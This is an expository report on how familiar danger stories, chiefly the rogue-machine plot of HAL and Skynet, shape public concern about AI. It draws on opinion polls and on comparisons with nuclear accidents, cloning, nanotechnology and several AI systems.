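# Familiar danger stories and public concern about advances in AI

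## What a danger story is and what the dispute is about

A danger story is a widely known plot about how a technology goes wrong, which people can apply to a new event without being told how. Researchers also call it a "cultural script". A famous one about artificial intelligence (AI), which this report calls the rogue-machine story, is about a machine with a will of its own that turns on the people who made it. Examples are the ship's computer HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and the defence network Skynet in *The Terminator* (1984). According to one explanation of public opinion about AI, people become alarmed by an advance when it resembles a danger story, and mostly don't worry about it otherwise.

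The explanation starts from a difference in how people reacted to three advances in AI. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins well enough to largely solve a problem biologists had worked on for half a century, and hardly anyone took it as a sign that machines might seize control. In 2022 programs that make a picture from a typed sentence reached the general public. Many illustrators were furious, but their complaints were about copying and lost commissions. Then, in early 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and the chatbot told some users it loved them. *Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), a paper against inflated claims about AI, cites a press report that treated the episode as one more step in Bing's becoming human. Commentators soon asked what such a machine might want.

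These contrasts are impressionistic, since they rest on the tone of commentary rather than on polls taken before and after each release. Still, they suggest that the size of a technical advance is a poor guide to the alarm it causes. The proposed reason, as given in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, an account of a research programme on AI in fiction, is that such technologies arrive "pre-loaded with meaning" and draw media attention out of proportion to what they can do. Two speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, argue more bluntly that a century of robot-takeover fiction has taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step, so the fear comes from culture rather than from an assessment of the risk.

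A capability leap is a marked advance in what AI systems can do, whether or not the public notices it; AlphaFold was one. A frame is a central idea that tells people what an issue is about. For example, a newspaper might present image generators as a matter of theft. Frames come in messages from journalists, companies or campaigners, whereas a danger story is something people already have in mind. Resonance is the extra force a message has when it matches ideas its audience already holds. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a report for the Associated Press, described the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction". They didn't need to name a particular story because readers already knew the kind they meant. Fit is how many parts of a danger story a real system or event appears to supply.

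### Attention, concern and the wish for rules

Whether an advance "alarmed the public" depends on what one counts. Attention means media coverage, searches and shared posts, and it does not track harm very well. Neri and Cozman (2020), as summarised by Altmeyer and colleagues, found that a warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking in a 2014 interview set off viral sharing on social media, while a death in a Tesla running on autopilot did not.

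Public concern here means worry about AI as measured by surveys. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans for six years how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who said they were "more concerned than excited" was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed within two points of that since.

Takeover concern is the narrower worry that AI will escape human control or destroy humanity, as distinct from worry about jobs, privacy, theft or fraud. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Even answers to that question can reflect other fears, since more respondents worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own.

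Support for regulation is an opinion about what governments should do, and a person can hold it without being afraid. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), frequent users of AI were more hopeful than anxious about it, by 40% to 26%, yet 62% of them wanted more regulation. The wording of a policy question can also make support for regulation look like fear of a takeover. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that large majorities in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many (roughly eight in ten) want it to protect workers.

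These measures don't always move together. YouGov (2025) found that worry about AI ending the human race had risen since March of that year, while the share of Americans expecting AI to cut jobs in their own industry had fallen. People can also believe AI is dangerous without making it a political priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Priority can also rise much faster than support for regulation. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who placed AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, while support for more regulation rose by six points.

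Anyone who says that a story causes alarm has to specify which measure of alarm it should change. For example, a chatbot's declaration of love might get heavy newspaper coverage for a week without changing any survey results.

### Where the rogue-machine story sits

People tell more than one danger story about AI. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) provides the best-known classification of these stories, based on a survey of 300 fictional and nonfictional works. It sorts the findings into four hopes, each paired with a fear.

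| Hope | Paired fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine gives people much longer lives | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more machine than human |
| Ease: machines free people from work | Obsolescence: machines make people redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against the people who built it |

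Each hope in the table depends on people keeping control, and it turns into the paired fear when they lose it. The rogue-machine story belongs in the last row. The machine that revolts is often one its makers built to dominate someone else, as with Skynet, which begins as a weapon. The other three fears don't require a machine with a will of its own. Someone who fears becoming redundant, for example, has a danger story in mind, though it may have no villain.

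The map records what writers have imagined, mostly in the English-speaking West, and audiences may not think in the same pairs. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested this by asking a representative British sample which of the eight ideas they had come across. In three of the pairs, the shares who recognised the hope and the fear were within six percentage points of each other, which supports the scheme. In the last pair, 44% knew of the fear, uprising, but only 30% knew of the hope, dominance. The rogue-machine story seems to circulate widely without the hope that is supposed to accompany it. However, the survey described the uprising by saying that AI might enable computers to become "more powerful than us", and a computer can be more powerful than its makers without turning on them.

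The plot is old. In the *Argonautica*, from the third century BCE, the bronze giant Talos dutifully guards Crete. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) added a maker who loses control of his creation. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" and had artificial workers rise up and kill almost all of humanity. Later versions include HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a calm-voiced computer that runs a spaceship and kills its crew, and Skynet in *The Terminator*, a military network with nuclear missiles. For decades, audiences have also had stories about artificial beings who serve faithfully, such as C-3PO in *Star Wars* and Data in *Star Trek*, and *Culture in the Code* (2026), an anthropological essay, sets these beside the dangerous ones.

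### The parts of the story

To judge fit one needs a list. The rogue-machine story has five parts:

- one identifiable machine, something a person can name and point to;
- speech or personality;
- goals of its own;
- power over weapons or vital systems;
- a turn against its makers.

HAL has all five. Most of the other classics fit a little less well. Čapek's robots are a mass rather than one machine, Frankenstein's creature controls no vital system, and Skynet hardly speaks. Since fit is a matter of degree even among the classics, one should not expect a real product to match all five fully.

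*Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) provides a wider sample of film robots to compare with the list. It covers 134 science-fiction films and series rated above 5 by users of IMDb, and catalogues 108 robots, counting each franchise's robot once. Speech and personality are prominent. Of the 108 robots, 74 had a humanoid shape, and 68 of those could deal with people at an almost human level. The team concluded that filmmakers treat speech as a necessary ability for an AI, one that gives it an identity. Most of the robots that look human also have short human names, like Ava in *Ex Machina*, which helps to make them identifiable. The team also observed that fictional robots tend to want to survive once they can make their own decisions, citing *2001*, where that wish leads to killing. Bodiless AIs most often control other machines, as VIKI does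 in *I, Robot* by commanding every robot in the city.

Most robots that played a servant or assistant did not turn against their makers. Of 59 such robots, 49 stayed loyal and ten did not. In about 15% of cases a servant robot leaves its assigned work during the film, but that group includes the gentle Andrew of *Bicentennial Man*, so leaving does not always mean threatening humans. Altmeyer and colleagues cite the same study as showing a common plot in which superior machines threaten humanity. The study discusses abuse of robots and their rebellion as a recurring theme, with examples, but never counts how many films have the plot. The one relevant number it reports, on loyalty, is evidence against the plot being common.

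The rogue-machine story could still help explain public fear, because the catalogue gives the Terminator and the flying assistant from *Flubber* one entry each, even though the Terminator is more famous. But the catalogue does rule out the simpler argument that people expect revolt because robots in films usually revolt. If HAL and Skynet dominate the public imagination, it is not because most film robots are like them. The sample also has limits, since nearly all the films were in English, most came from the United States or Western Europe, and the team left out Japanese animation, an omission it calls a huge drawback.

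### How strong a claim

Someone who says that people fear AI "because of *The Terminator*" could mean several things, and they are not equally easy to defend.

The strongest version of the claim is that the public won't worry about an advance in AI, however large, unless it fits a danger story. A single clear case of broad concern about an advance that matched no story in circulation would refute this. But a determined theorist can nearly always find a matching story afterwards. If people worry about deepfakes, for example, there are plenty of old tales about impostors. To test the claim fairly, researchers have to fix the stories and their parts before looking at the polls, and specify whether any danger story counts or only the rogue-machine story. If only the rogue-machine story counts, the claim can't explain public concern in general, since people worry about their jobs without picturing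 a machine revolt. It could still be right about concern over an AI takeover.

Asking about takeover concern has its own problem, however, because that concern is more or less the worry that the rogue-machine story will come true. The question already describes the story, so we learn little from finding that people who express the worry have the story in mind. We would learn more if takeover concern rose after events that fit the story and did not change after equally large events that didn't fit it.

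A different claim is that the story is sufficient, meaning that concern rises whenever an event that fits it reaches the public. A widely reported event with most of the five parts, followed by flat polls, would refute this claim. Differences between groups also count against it. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives have presumably seen the same films, so knowing the story was not enough to raise concern among them.

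In the modest version, fit is a contributing cause that adds some concern to what people's stakes in the technology, their experience of it and the volume of news would have produced anyway. Refuting this requires comparisons in which those other things are equal and fit makes no difference, and experiments are the obvious way to get them. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions before and after reading passages that described AI in more or less human terms, and any immediate effects on their opinions were modest. The experiment tested only one part of the story, personality, in one sitting. It cannot reproduce forty years of *Terminator* films, and a defender of the modest claim could reasonably discount any single result like it. A run of null results from studies large enough to detect a small effect would be harder to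 discount.

There are four main positions on these claims. The ready-story view is that the public needs a plot it already knows to become alarmed, and that AI causes alarm when a system looks like HAL. A second view accepts that stories matter but holds that each advance brings a different story to mind, so image generators made people think of theft rather than revolt. Sceptics about stories think people respond to what they stand to gain or lose, to their own contact with AI and to the amount of coverage. They can easily explain the AlphaFold puzzle, because a protein program promises medicine, and half of the Americans surveyed by Navigator Research chose health and science as one of the two things about AI that make them most hopeful. The fourth view is that the familiar story makes real danger harder to see or to believe, because people watch for gun-toting robots and overlook a biased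 algorithm, in an example from Cave and colleagues, or because a true warning sounds too much like a film.

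## The case that alarm needs a ready story: nuclear power, cloning and nanotechnology

The best evidence for the ready-story view comes from technologies older than AI, above all nuclear power. Americans viewed nuclear reactors favorably for about twenty years and then much less favorably, so we can compare an accident from each period. If people need a story before they become alarmed, the earlier accident should have caused little alarm even though it was serious.

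### Interpretive packages

The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani set out the theory in 1989. They studied how American television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns had covered nuclear power since 1945, and sorted the coverage into what they called interpretive packages. A package consists of a frame and the devices that bring it to mind, such as a metaphor, catchphrase, picture or comparison with a past event. It usually also includes an account of causes and a view of what should happen next. Because the parts belong together, a journalist only has to supply one of them. If a cartoonist draws a reactor as a genie leaving its bottle, readers can fill in the rest of the argument.

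On this theory, people work out what a reactor accident means from the packages in circulation, their own experience and what their friends say. Several packages usually compete over the same issue. One may win because it resonates with plots the audience already knows, because powerful people promote it, or because it suits the way reporters work. So even in Gamson and Modigliani's own theory, a familiar story is one of several reasons a package may win.

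For the first two decades, the "progress package" had little competition. Del Pero (2015), in *'We Are All Harrisburg'*, a history of American nuclear policy, quotes a description of the package as treating nuclear power "in terms of society's commitment to technological development and economic growth". Disney published a children's book, *Our Friend the Atom*, in 1956. Even the student radicals who wrote the Port Huron Statement in 1962 looked forward to small communities running on nuclear energy. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, reports that 69% of Americans polled in 1956 had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community, and that in 1960 supporters of generating electricity from atomic power outnumbered opponents 64% to 6%.

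Yet frightening stories about the atom were already widespread. *From Activism to Apathy*, Paul Boyer's history of American attitudes to nuclear weapons, describes a national scare in 1959, when radioactive strontium from bomb tests turned up in wheat and milk. Such stories began before physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. In *My chat transcript with Spencer Weart*, an interview with the historian of nuclear fear, Weart mentions a 1901 novel in which a terrorist carries an atomic device. He also mentions H. G. Wells, who imagined atomic war destroying civilisation and the survivors going on to drive atomic-powered cars.

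This order of events helps the ready-story view, since people can't have made up the story afterwards to justify their alarm. But it also makes it harder to explain why so few Americans objected to reactors in 1960, when they had known for decades that atoms could destroy the world and had just been through a fallout scare. Gamson and Modigliani's answer is that people thought about the military and peaceful uses of nuclear energy separately, and associated the frightening images with the military ones. A danger story can therefore be very widely known and still have no effect on how people see a closely related technology until they see that technology as a case of the story.

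### Fermi and Three Mile Island

In October 1966 part of the fuel melted in the Enrico Fermi plant near Monroe, Michigan. It was the country's first commercial breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses. Repairs took four years, the reactor performed poorly afterwards, and its owners gave it up in 1972. Gamson and Modigliani were interested in how little notice the accident drew. Reporters in 1966 had little besides the progress package to interpret it with, and in that package a damaged reactor is a technical setback.

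Reactors did have opponents by 1966. Del Pero describes Californians who stopped a plant at Bodega Bay and New Yorkers who kept one out of their city, but says the early critics talked mostly about spoiled scenery and seldom about safety. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis by Olds that borrows Gamson and Modigliani's method, finds four successive packages in anti-nuclear rhetoric, the first of which is "Pandora's Box". It also concludes that this rhetoric exists beyond what the media report. So the claim about 1966 can only be that no frightening interpretation of reactors had reached the general public. One had by 1975, when the journalist John G. Fuller published a book whose title claimed that the country had almost lost Detroit. The book was about the Fermi accident, which had passed almost unnoticed nine years earlier.

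On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and drained cooling water from the reactor. A faulty indicator light showed the valve as closed, and part of the core melted before the operators recovered control. Twelve days earlier, *The China Syndrome* had opened in more than six hundred American cinemas. Jane Fonda plays a television reporter who witnesses a near accident at a nuclear plant, which the company passes off as a routine malfunction. In the film, too, a faulty instrument shows the operators the wrong water level. A physicist warns Fonda's character that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" uninhabitable.

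Reporters immediately compared the accident to the film. *Time* wrote that the plant spokesman's statements sounded like lines from the script, and *Newsweek* ran images from the film with its coverage. *Rolling Stone* sent Mike Gray, who had co-written the screenplay. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, he waited in the nearest tavern for the workers to come off shift, as the journalists in his film do. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* identifies two frames that took over the news, and the film had supplied a plot for each. The first, "runaway technology", is close to the Pandora's box frame, which presents a technology as running out of control and leading to disaster. The second, "public accountability", directs attention to whether companies and officials can be trusted.

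Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it. Just afterwards, the two sides were level at about 45% each, although nobody had died. This accident had a ready story and caused national alarm, while another serious accident without such a story had drawn little notice. Few historical comparisons could support the ready-story view better.

### How much the film explains

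The two accidents differ in much more than the stories available to interpret them. Del Pero argues that nuclear power suffered in the 1970s because people became more aware of ecology and lost faith in experts and politicians, the industry habitually oversold itself, and regulation tightened. Many more people also lived near a reactor. And Three Mile Island was more frightening to live through. The governor advised pregnant women and families with small children to leave the area, while officials disagreed in public about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. (It couldn't have, because the reactor was producing no oxygen for the hydrogen to burn with.) With so many differences, we can't isolate the effect of a story by comparing just these two accidents.

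*Influence of climate change and accidents on perception differs among energy technologies*, a 2025 study of a larger set of accidents, measured how far support for each energy source dipped on social media after accidents that made the news. Support often didn't dip after deadly coal or natural gas accidents. It dipped after half of the nuclear incidents, including small ones, and after 31% of the hydroelectric ones. Deaths are evidently a poor guide to the reaction, as one would expect if nuclear power has a danger story and gas has none. But support didn't dip after the other half of the nuclear incidents, which also made the news, so even the best-known danger story didn't guarantee a reaction.

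Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls, shows that opinion had turned before either the film or the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978 the pollster Harris found Americans opposed to having a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%, a sharp reversal from earlier years. When CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the question shortly after the accident, the answers had hardly changed.

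Beliefs about safety changed even less. Harris asked how safe nuclear plants were in October 1978, before the film and the accident, and again in the week after the accident. The share answering "not so safe" rose by two percentage points, to 30%, and the share who thought the plants at least somewhat safe rose from 64% to 67%. These results don't fit well with the idea that *The China Syndrome* taught Americans to see reactors as bombs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report on the accident described the film's effect on public perceptions as "immeasurable", implying that it was large, but the effect may have been too small to measure.

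The accident frightened people. In one national poll, 41% were "deeply disturbed" by it, and 22% of people in the East were extremely worried about their own or their family's safety. But people's general opinion of how safe reactors are didn't change much. A defender of the ready-story view could reply that years of anti-nuclear campaigning had already put the story in place by October 1978, and that the accident only triggered it. That's plausible, but then the campaigners deserve most of the credit and the film very little.

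The alarm also faded. In the Harris series, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident. The lead shrank to one point afterward, recovered to 19 by August, and fell again in the autumn when a presidential commission published its findings. By January 1980 it was 12 points. The story was as familiar in August as in April, so something else must explain the recovery. The sociologist Allan Mazur would attribute it to news coverage. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994), he argues that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the volume of reporting.

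Distrust is the other recurring cause. A spokesman for Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission soon afterwards declared that one was possible. Resources reports that majorities in poll after poll accused the company of hiding the danger. The presidential commission analysed the first week of press coverage, and according to Power Magazine 60% of the passages that leaned clearly one way were reassuring, so scare stories in the press are not to blame for this distrust. The China Syndrome may have prepared people to suspect a cover-up, but anyone who had watched the company issue and withdraw assurances for three days had good reason to distrust it regardless of the film.

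Public concern about nuclear power declined in the long run, even though the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 gave the danger story more evidence by spreading radiation across a continent. Big Think describes the disaster as strengthening the runaway frame, so the later decline suggests that the story alone is not enough to sustain concern. Physics World's *Nuclear fear revisited* reports Weart's explanation that much of the fear of reactors was displaced fear of nuclear war and ebbed as the Cold War ended. He adds that the accidents put an end to the industry's utopian promises and cut the number of new reactors, which left the anti-nuclear movement with less to oppose.

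A writer on AI governance has nevertheless drawn practical advice from the Three Mile Island accident. The writer is 90% confident that if an AI system causes visible damage short of a catastrophe, the public's response will depend less on the size of the accident than on earlier discussion of the risk (including fiction), media coverage, and attitudes to whoever is responsible. The writer therefore advises people who want AI regulated to shape the discussion beforehand, perhaps by releasing a film or an episode of a series like *Black Mirror* that shows a realistic AI takeover. The writer concedes that a single case is weak evidence and that the probabilities rest more on prior beliefs than on Three Mile Island.

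The concession is fair, and the polls make the advice look even weaker. They suggest that a decade of organised opposition did more to raise public concern than a thriller that happened to open twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident. The advice about distrust holds up better. The writer expects the public to react faster because it already distrusts large technology companies, and the polls support suspicion of the company more clearly than any other part of the Three Mile Island story.

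### Dolly and Frankenstein

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Within days President Clinton asked his bioethics commission for an urgent report, and soon afterwards he barred federal funding for human cloning. Nobody had cloned a human, and the leader of the Roslin team opposed doing so.

In *Frankenstein's Footsteps* (1998), Jon Turney argues that Mary Shelley's plot has long served as a script for public arguments about biology. It is so familiar that the name Frankenstein alone calls up the ambitious scientist, the unnatural creation and the loss of control. Brigitte Nerlich, David Clarke and Robert Dingwall found that people debating Dolly drew on *Frankenstein*, Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and *The Boys from Brazil*, a thriller about clones of Hitler. Very few people knew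 how the cloning had worked, and the novels gave them a way to reason about it.

Cloning also provides a neater comparison than the two reactors. A year before Dolly, the same institute announced two other cloned sheep, Megan and Morag, grown from the cells of an embryo. Biologists took the result seriously, but the wider public hardly noticed it. Dolly was a technical advance of roughly similar size, but she caused alarm. Unlike Megan and Morag, she was a copy of an adult, which fitted the familiar stories about copying a person who already exists. The comparison isn't perfect, because many biologists had thought it impossible to clone a mammal from an adult cell, so Dolly was also bigger scientific news.

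It is less clear which story was responsible. Dolly was placid and never escaped, so her case doesn't match the end of *Frankenstein*. *The Boys from Brazil* fits better, but choosing the best match after the event makes the ready-story view hard to refute. Many people also objected to human cloning because of beliefs about religion or family that they could have held without reading any novel. The reaction to Dolly is good evidence that a fitting story speeds up alarm and influences the form it takes, but much weaker evidence that people need such a story to become alarmed.

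Other episodes in biology suggest that a ready story is not enough to cause alarm. When Louise Brown, the first baby conceived outside the body, was born in England in 1978, commentators invoked *Brave New World* and *Frankenstein*, but the procedure became ordinary medicine. In 1992 an American academic coined the word "Frankenfood" for genetically modified crops. Most of the resistance came from Europe, while many Americans stayed relaxed about eating them, although *Frankenstein* is equally well known in both places. The British, however, had a recent reason to doubt official reassurance. Their government had insisted for years that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people.

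### Grey goo

Nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, had an alarming danger story almost from the start. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned of tiny machines that could copy themselves without limit and consume the living world, an outcome that became famous as "grey goo". Michael Crichton used a related idea in his bestselling thriller *Prey* (2002), in which a swarm of microscopic robots escapes from a desert laboratory and hunts people.

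Broad alarm did not follow. *Public perceptions about nanotechnology* (Cobb and Macoubrie, 2004) reports the first nationally representative survey of Americans' views on nanotechnology. The survey polled 1,536 adults by telephone, according to *Nanotechnology and the Public*, Multimedia Research's review of the early surveys. Respondents were more hopeful than worried and expected more benefits than risks. For the most important benefit, 57% chose better ways to detect and treat disease. The risk they most wanted to avoid was losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices, which has little to do with Drexler's scenario. They also had little trust in business leaders to protect them from harm.

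Macoubrie followed this up a year later with *Informed Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology and Trust in Government* (2005). Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (2005), which announced the study, reported that Americans still welcomed the medical promise but worried that nobody had done enough research on long-term effects, and wanted to know that government and industry could manage the risks. The most common concerns in Macoubrie's research included military uses, health, the environment and privacy. None of these requires a machine that copies itself, so people's reservations about nanotechnology came from somewhere other than *Prey*.

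A defender of the ready-story view has two replies. The first is that most people had never heard of nanotechnology, so a story about it couldn't alarm them. In a British survey for the Royal Society in 2004, only 29% said they had heard of it and 19% could offer any definition. But if ignorance explained the lack of alarm, alarm should grow with knowledge, and early polls suggested the opposite. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) notes that the few people who said they knew a lot were substantially more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks. That might only mean that enthusiasts read more about it, so the researchers ran an experiment in which some participants received balanced information. Of those who received it, people with individualist, pro-business values tended to conclude that nanotechnology was safe, while people with egalitarian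 values tended to conclude that it was dangerous.

The second reply is better. No laboratory had built anything like Crichton's swarm, and the products that reached the shops were things like sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers. Nanotechnology had a danger story but no event to fit it. The case therefore shows that a frightening story isn't enough by itself, but not what would have happened if a real accident had looked like *Prey*. Accepting this reply makes the ready-story view more modest, because it means a story causes little alarm until something happens that people can recognise as an example of it.

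## Why talking chatbots fit the rogue-machine story and scientific tools do not

If a danger story causes alarm only once something fits it, then AI systems should cause more alarm the more parts of the rogue-machine story they fit. The table shows which of the story's five parts each of four systems fit when it became famous. The systems are AlphaFold; Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997; the image generators of 2022; and ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. The entries are this report's own judgments, and a reader could reasonably disagree with several of them.

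| Part of the story | AlphaFold | Deep Blue | Image generators | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One identifiable machine | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Speech or personality | No | No | No | Yes |
| Goals of its own | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Power over weapons or vital systems | No | No | No | No |
| A turn against its makers | No | No | No | No |

If "partly" counts as half, ChatGPT supplies two and a half of the five parts, Deep Blue one and a half, and AlphaFold and the image generators half a part each. So even the best match has only half the story, and it lacks the frightening parts, the weapons and the revolt. The ready-story view therefore works only if people fill in what is missing, much as Gamson and Modigliani's newspaper readers could complete an argument about reactors from a single cartoon. AlphaFold and the image generators match the story equally well, but only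 the image generators made anyone furious. Illustrators were complaining about theft, which is not part of the rogue-machine story.

### A protein program and a chess computer

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. It folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. AlphaFold only predicts that shape from the amino acid sequence and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is, so nothing in its output could be mistaken for a wish. More than three million researchers use it, according to Google's *Here's how researchers in Asia-Pacific are using AlphaFold*, but most other people have never seen it run and wouldn't know what to type into it.

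AlphaFold also came with an optimistic story. *AlphaFold*, DeepMind's own account of the program's first five years (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), called it proof that AI can be "a powerful tool to advance science" and pointed to the Nobel Prize it had earned. Companies are expected to praise their own products, but journalists praised AlphaFold too. Kahn's (2025) headline, *Five years on, Google DeepMind’s AlphaFold shows why science may be AI’s killer app*, suggested no danger. In the scheme of *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, AlphaFold belongs with the hope for immortality, which is paired with the fear of inhumanity, so even a pessimistic version of its story would not be about a machine uprising like Skynet's.

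Deep Blue is closer to the rogue-machine story. It was a particular machine that people could point to, and it had an opponent and an aim. But its aim did not extend beyond the chess game, and an IBM employee had to sit across from Kasparov and move the pieces for it. When one of its moves surprised Kasparov, he suspected that human players were secretly helping it, which is nearly the reverse of the rogue-machine plot. IBM later refused him a rematch and retired the machine.

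Newer game programs have the same limit. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the war game *StarCraft II*, commands whole armies, but only on a screen, and a losing player can quit the game. AlphaGo's victory in South Korea in 2016 did unsettle many people there. Still, people have to imagine most of the steps between a program winning a game and a machine taking over the planet.

### The part that chatbots supply

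People remember HAL mainly as a voice. The film shows only a red lens and some panels, so the audience learns HAL's character from what it says and how calmly it says it. The astronaut outside the ship learns of the revolt when HAL politely refuses to open a door. A system that can hold a conversation may therefore remind people of HAL, even without a body or a spaceship.

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of human writing to predict the next word. OpenAI then trained the model further to reply as a helpful assistant. People usually write "I think" or "I'd rather not" because they have a thought or preference to express, and a program that imitates their writing produces the same kinds of sentences. Readers have spent their lives inferring people's intentions from such sentences, and they don't need a theory of machine consciousness to do the same with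 a chatbot. Altmeyer and colleagues remark that a Swiss army knife is also a good general-purpose tool, yet nobody wonders whether it is intelligent. They think human-like communication and media images of threatening robots together make it easy to believe inflated claims about AI.

Because chatbots talk, users can also ask them whether they would like to be free, which nobody can ask AlphaFold. A "yes" can remind people of HAL, but so can a "no", because it sounds like a lie HAL would have told the crew. A chatbot can easily produce either answer because its training text includes a great deal of science fiction. This helps explain why a few declarations of love from Bing's chatbot started a discussion of what the machine wanted.

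Some evidence suggests that speech leads people to see a mind in a machine. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT's ability to plan and act, and its ability to sense and feel. Both ratings rose after participants saw only three short prompts and ChatGPT's replies. In a nationally representative American survey that the paper also cites, 10% of people believed ChatGPT was sentient, meaning it could have good and bad experiences.

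But machines had been talking to people long before 2022. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA turned users' statements back into questions, and some users confided in it. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa speak aloud, and Alexa can control a house's lights and locks, which is closer to HAL's job than anything ChatGPT did in 2022. People worried that these assistants were listening to them, but few seem to have expected them to seize power. A defender of the ready-story view could reply that Siri only carries out commands, and that people don't sense a mind until a machine can keep up a conversation. That may well be right, but it would mean that what matters is the ability to converse well, which was also the technical advance. In ChatGPT's case, then, we can't separate fit with the story from the size of the capability leap.

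A human-like manner may also reassure people. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of chatbots that help people make decisions, predicted that how human a chatbot seems would affect how risky people find it, but not whether it would seem more or less risky. Earlier work had linked human-likeness to greater perceived risk, though the link depended on the system's design, and trust might complicate it further. Someone who chats happily with an assistant every day may find HAL less plausible.

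### A silent tool with a different danger story

A scientific tool can still frighten people if it fits a different danger story. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, to discuss how someone might misuse its software. Sean Ekins, the company's head, and his colleague Fabio Urbina showed that a model designed to propose medicines could propose poisons instead, including known chemical weapons. They did not make or test any of the molecules. In March 2022 they and two specialists in weapons policy published the result as a warning in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

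The software did not talk, had no wishes, and did what its operators asked. The danger was that someone else might use it to do harm. This fits the story of an invention that falls into the wrong hands, which needs a human villain. Among Cave and Dihal's categories, it is closest to dominance, as seen by the people dominated.

The article got a great deal of attention. An announcement from one co-author's university, King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), called it a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to look for drugs. According to NCBiotech's *Collaborations Pharmaceuticals Featured in New Netflix Documentary, Highlights Risks of AI*, the study went viral, and Ekins met officials from the White House science office, the CIA, and the Defense and State Departments. Ekins wrote in *Why did we publish on Dual Use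 of AI?* that it had alarmed many people, including him. Some members of the public emailed to ask for the molecules, which he refused to share.

Experts disagreed about how much the result meant. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* quotes Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist, who pointed out that in past weapons programmes, what looked possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought regulation could be premature. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher, replied in effect that a quick supply of candidates could still speed up such a programme. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug design, takes the middle position that the demonstration proved how easily someone can redirect such a model, but not that the proposed molecules are toxic.

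So a tool with almost no elements of the rogue-machine story can cause alarm, at least among officials and specialists. No pollster seems to have asked about it, so its effect on public concern is unknown. The plot doesn't fully explain the attention, because the timing was also unusually favorable, as it was with Three Mile Island and *The China Syndrome*. The article appeared during a war waged by a country with a reputation for using chemical weapons, and Ekins thought it would probably have received less attention at another time.

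Coverage of the case then turned to the rogue-machine story. Raleigh Magazine (2023) told readers that this wasn't a plotline from *The Matrix*, a film in which machines have enslaved humanity. Ekins appeared in Netflix's *Unknown: Killer Robots* (2023), a documentary about military AI, and CinemaBlend titled its article on the trailer *Netflix's First Look At Killer Robots Documentary Is Like Black Mirror Meets Terminator*. A local magazine and a film site are thin evidence, but they suggest that people may think of the rogue-machine story even when the danger plainly comes from a human.

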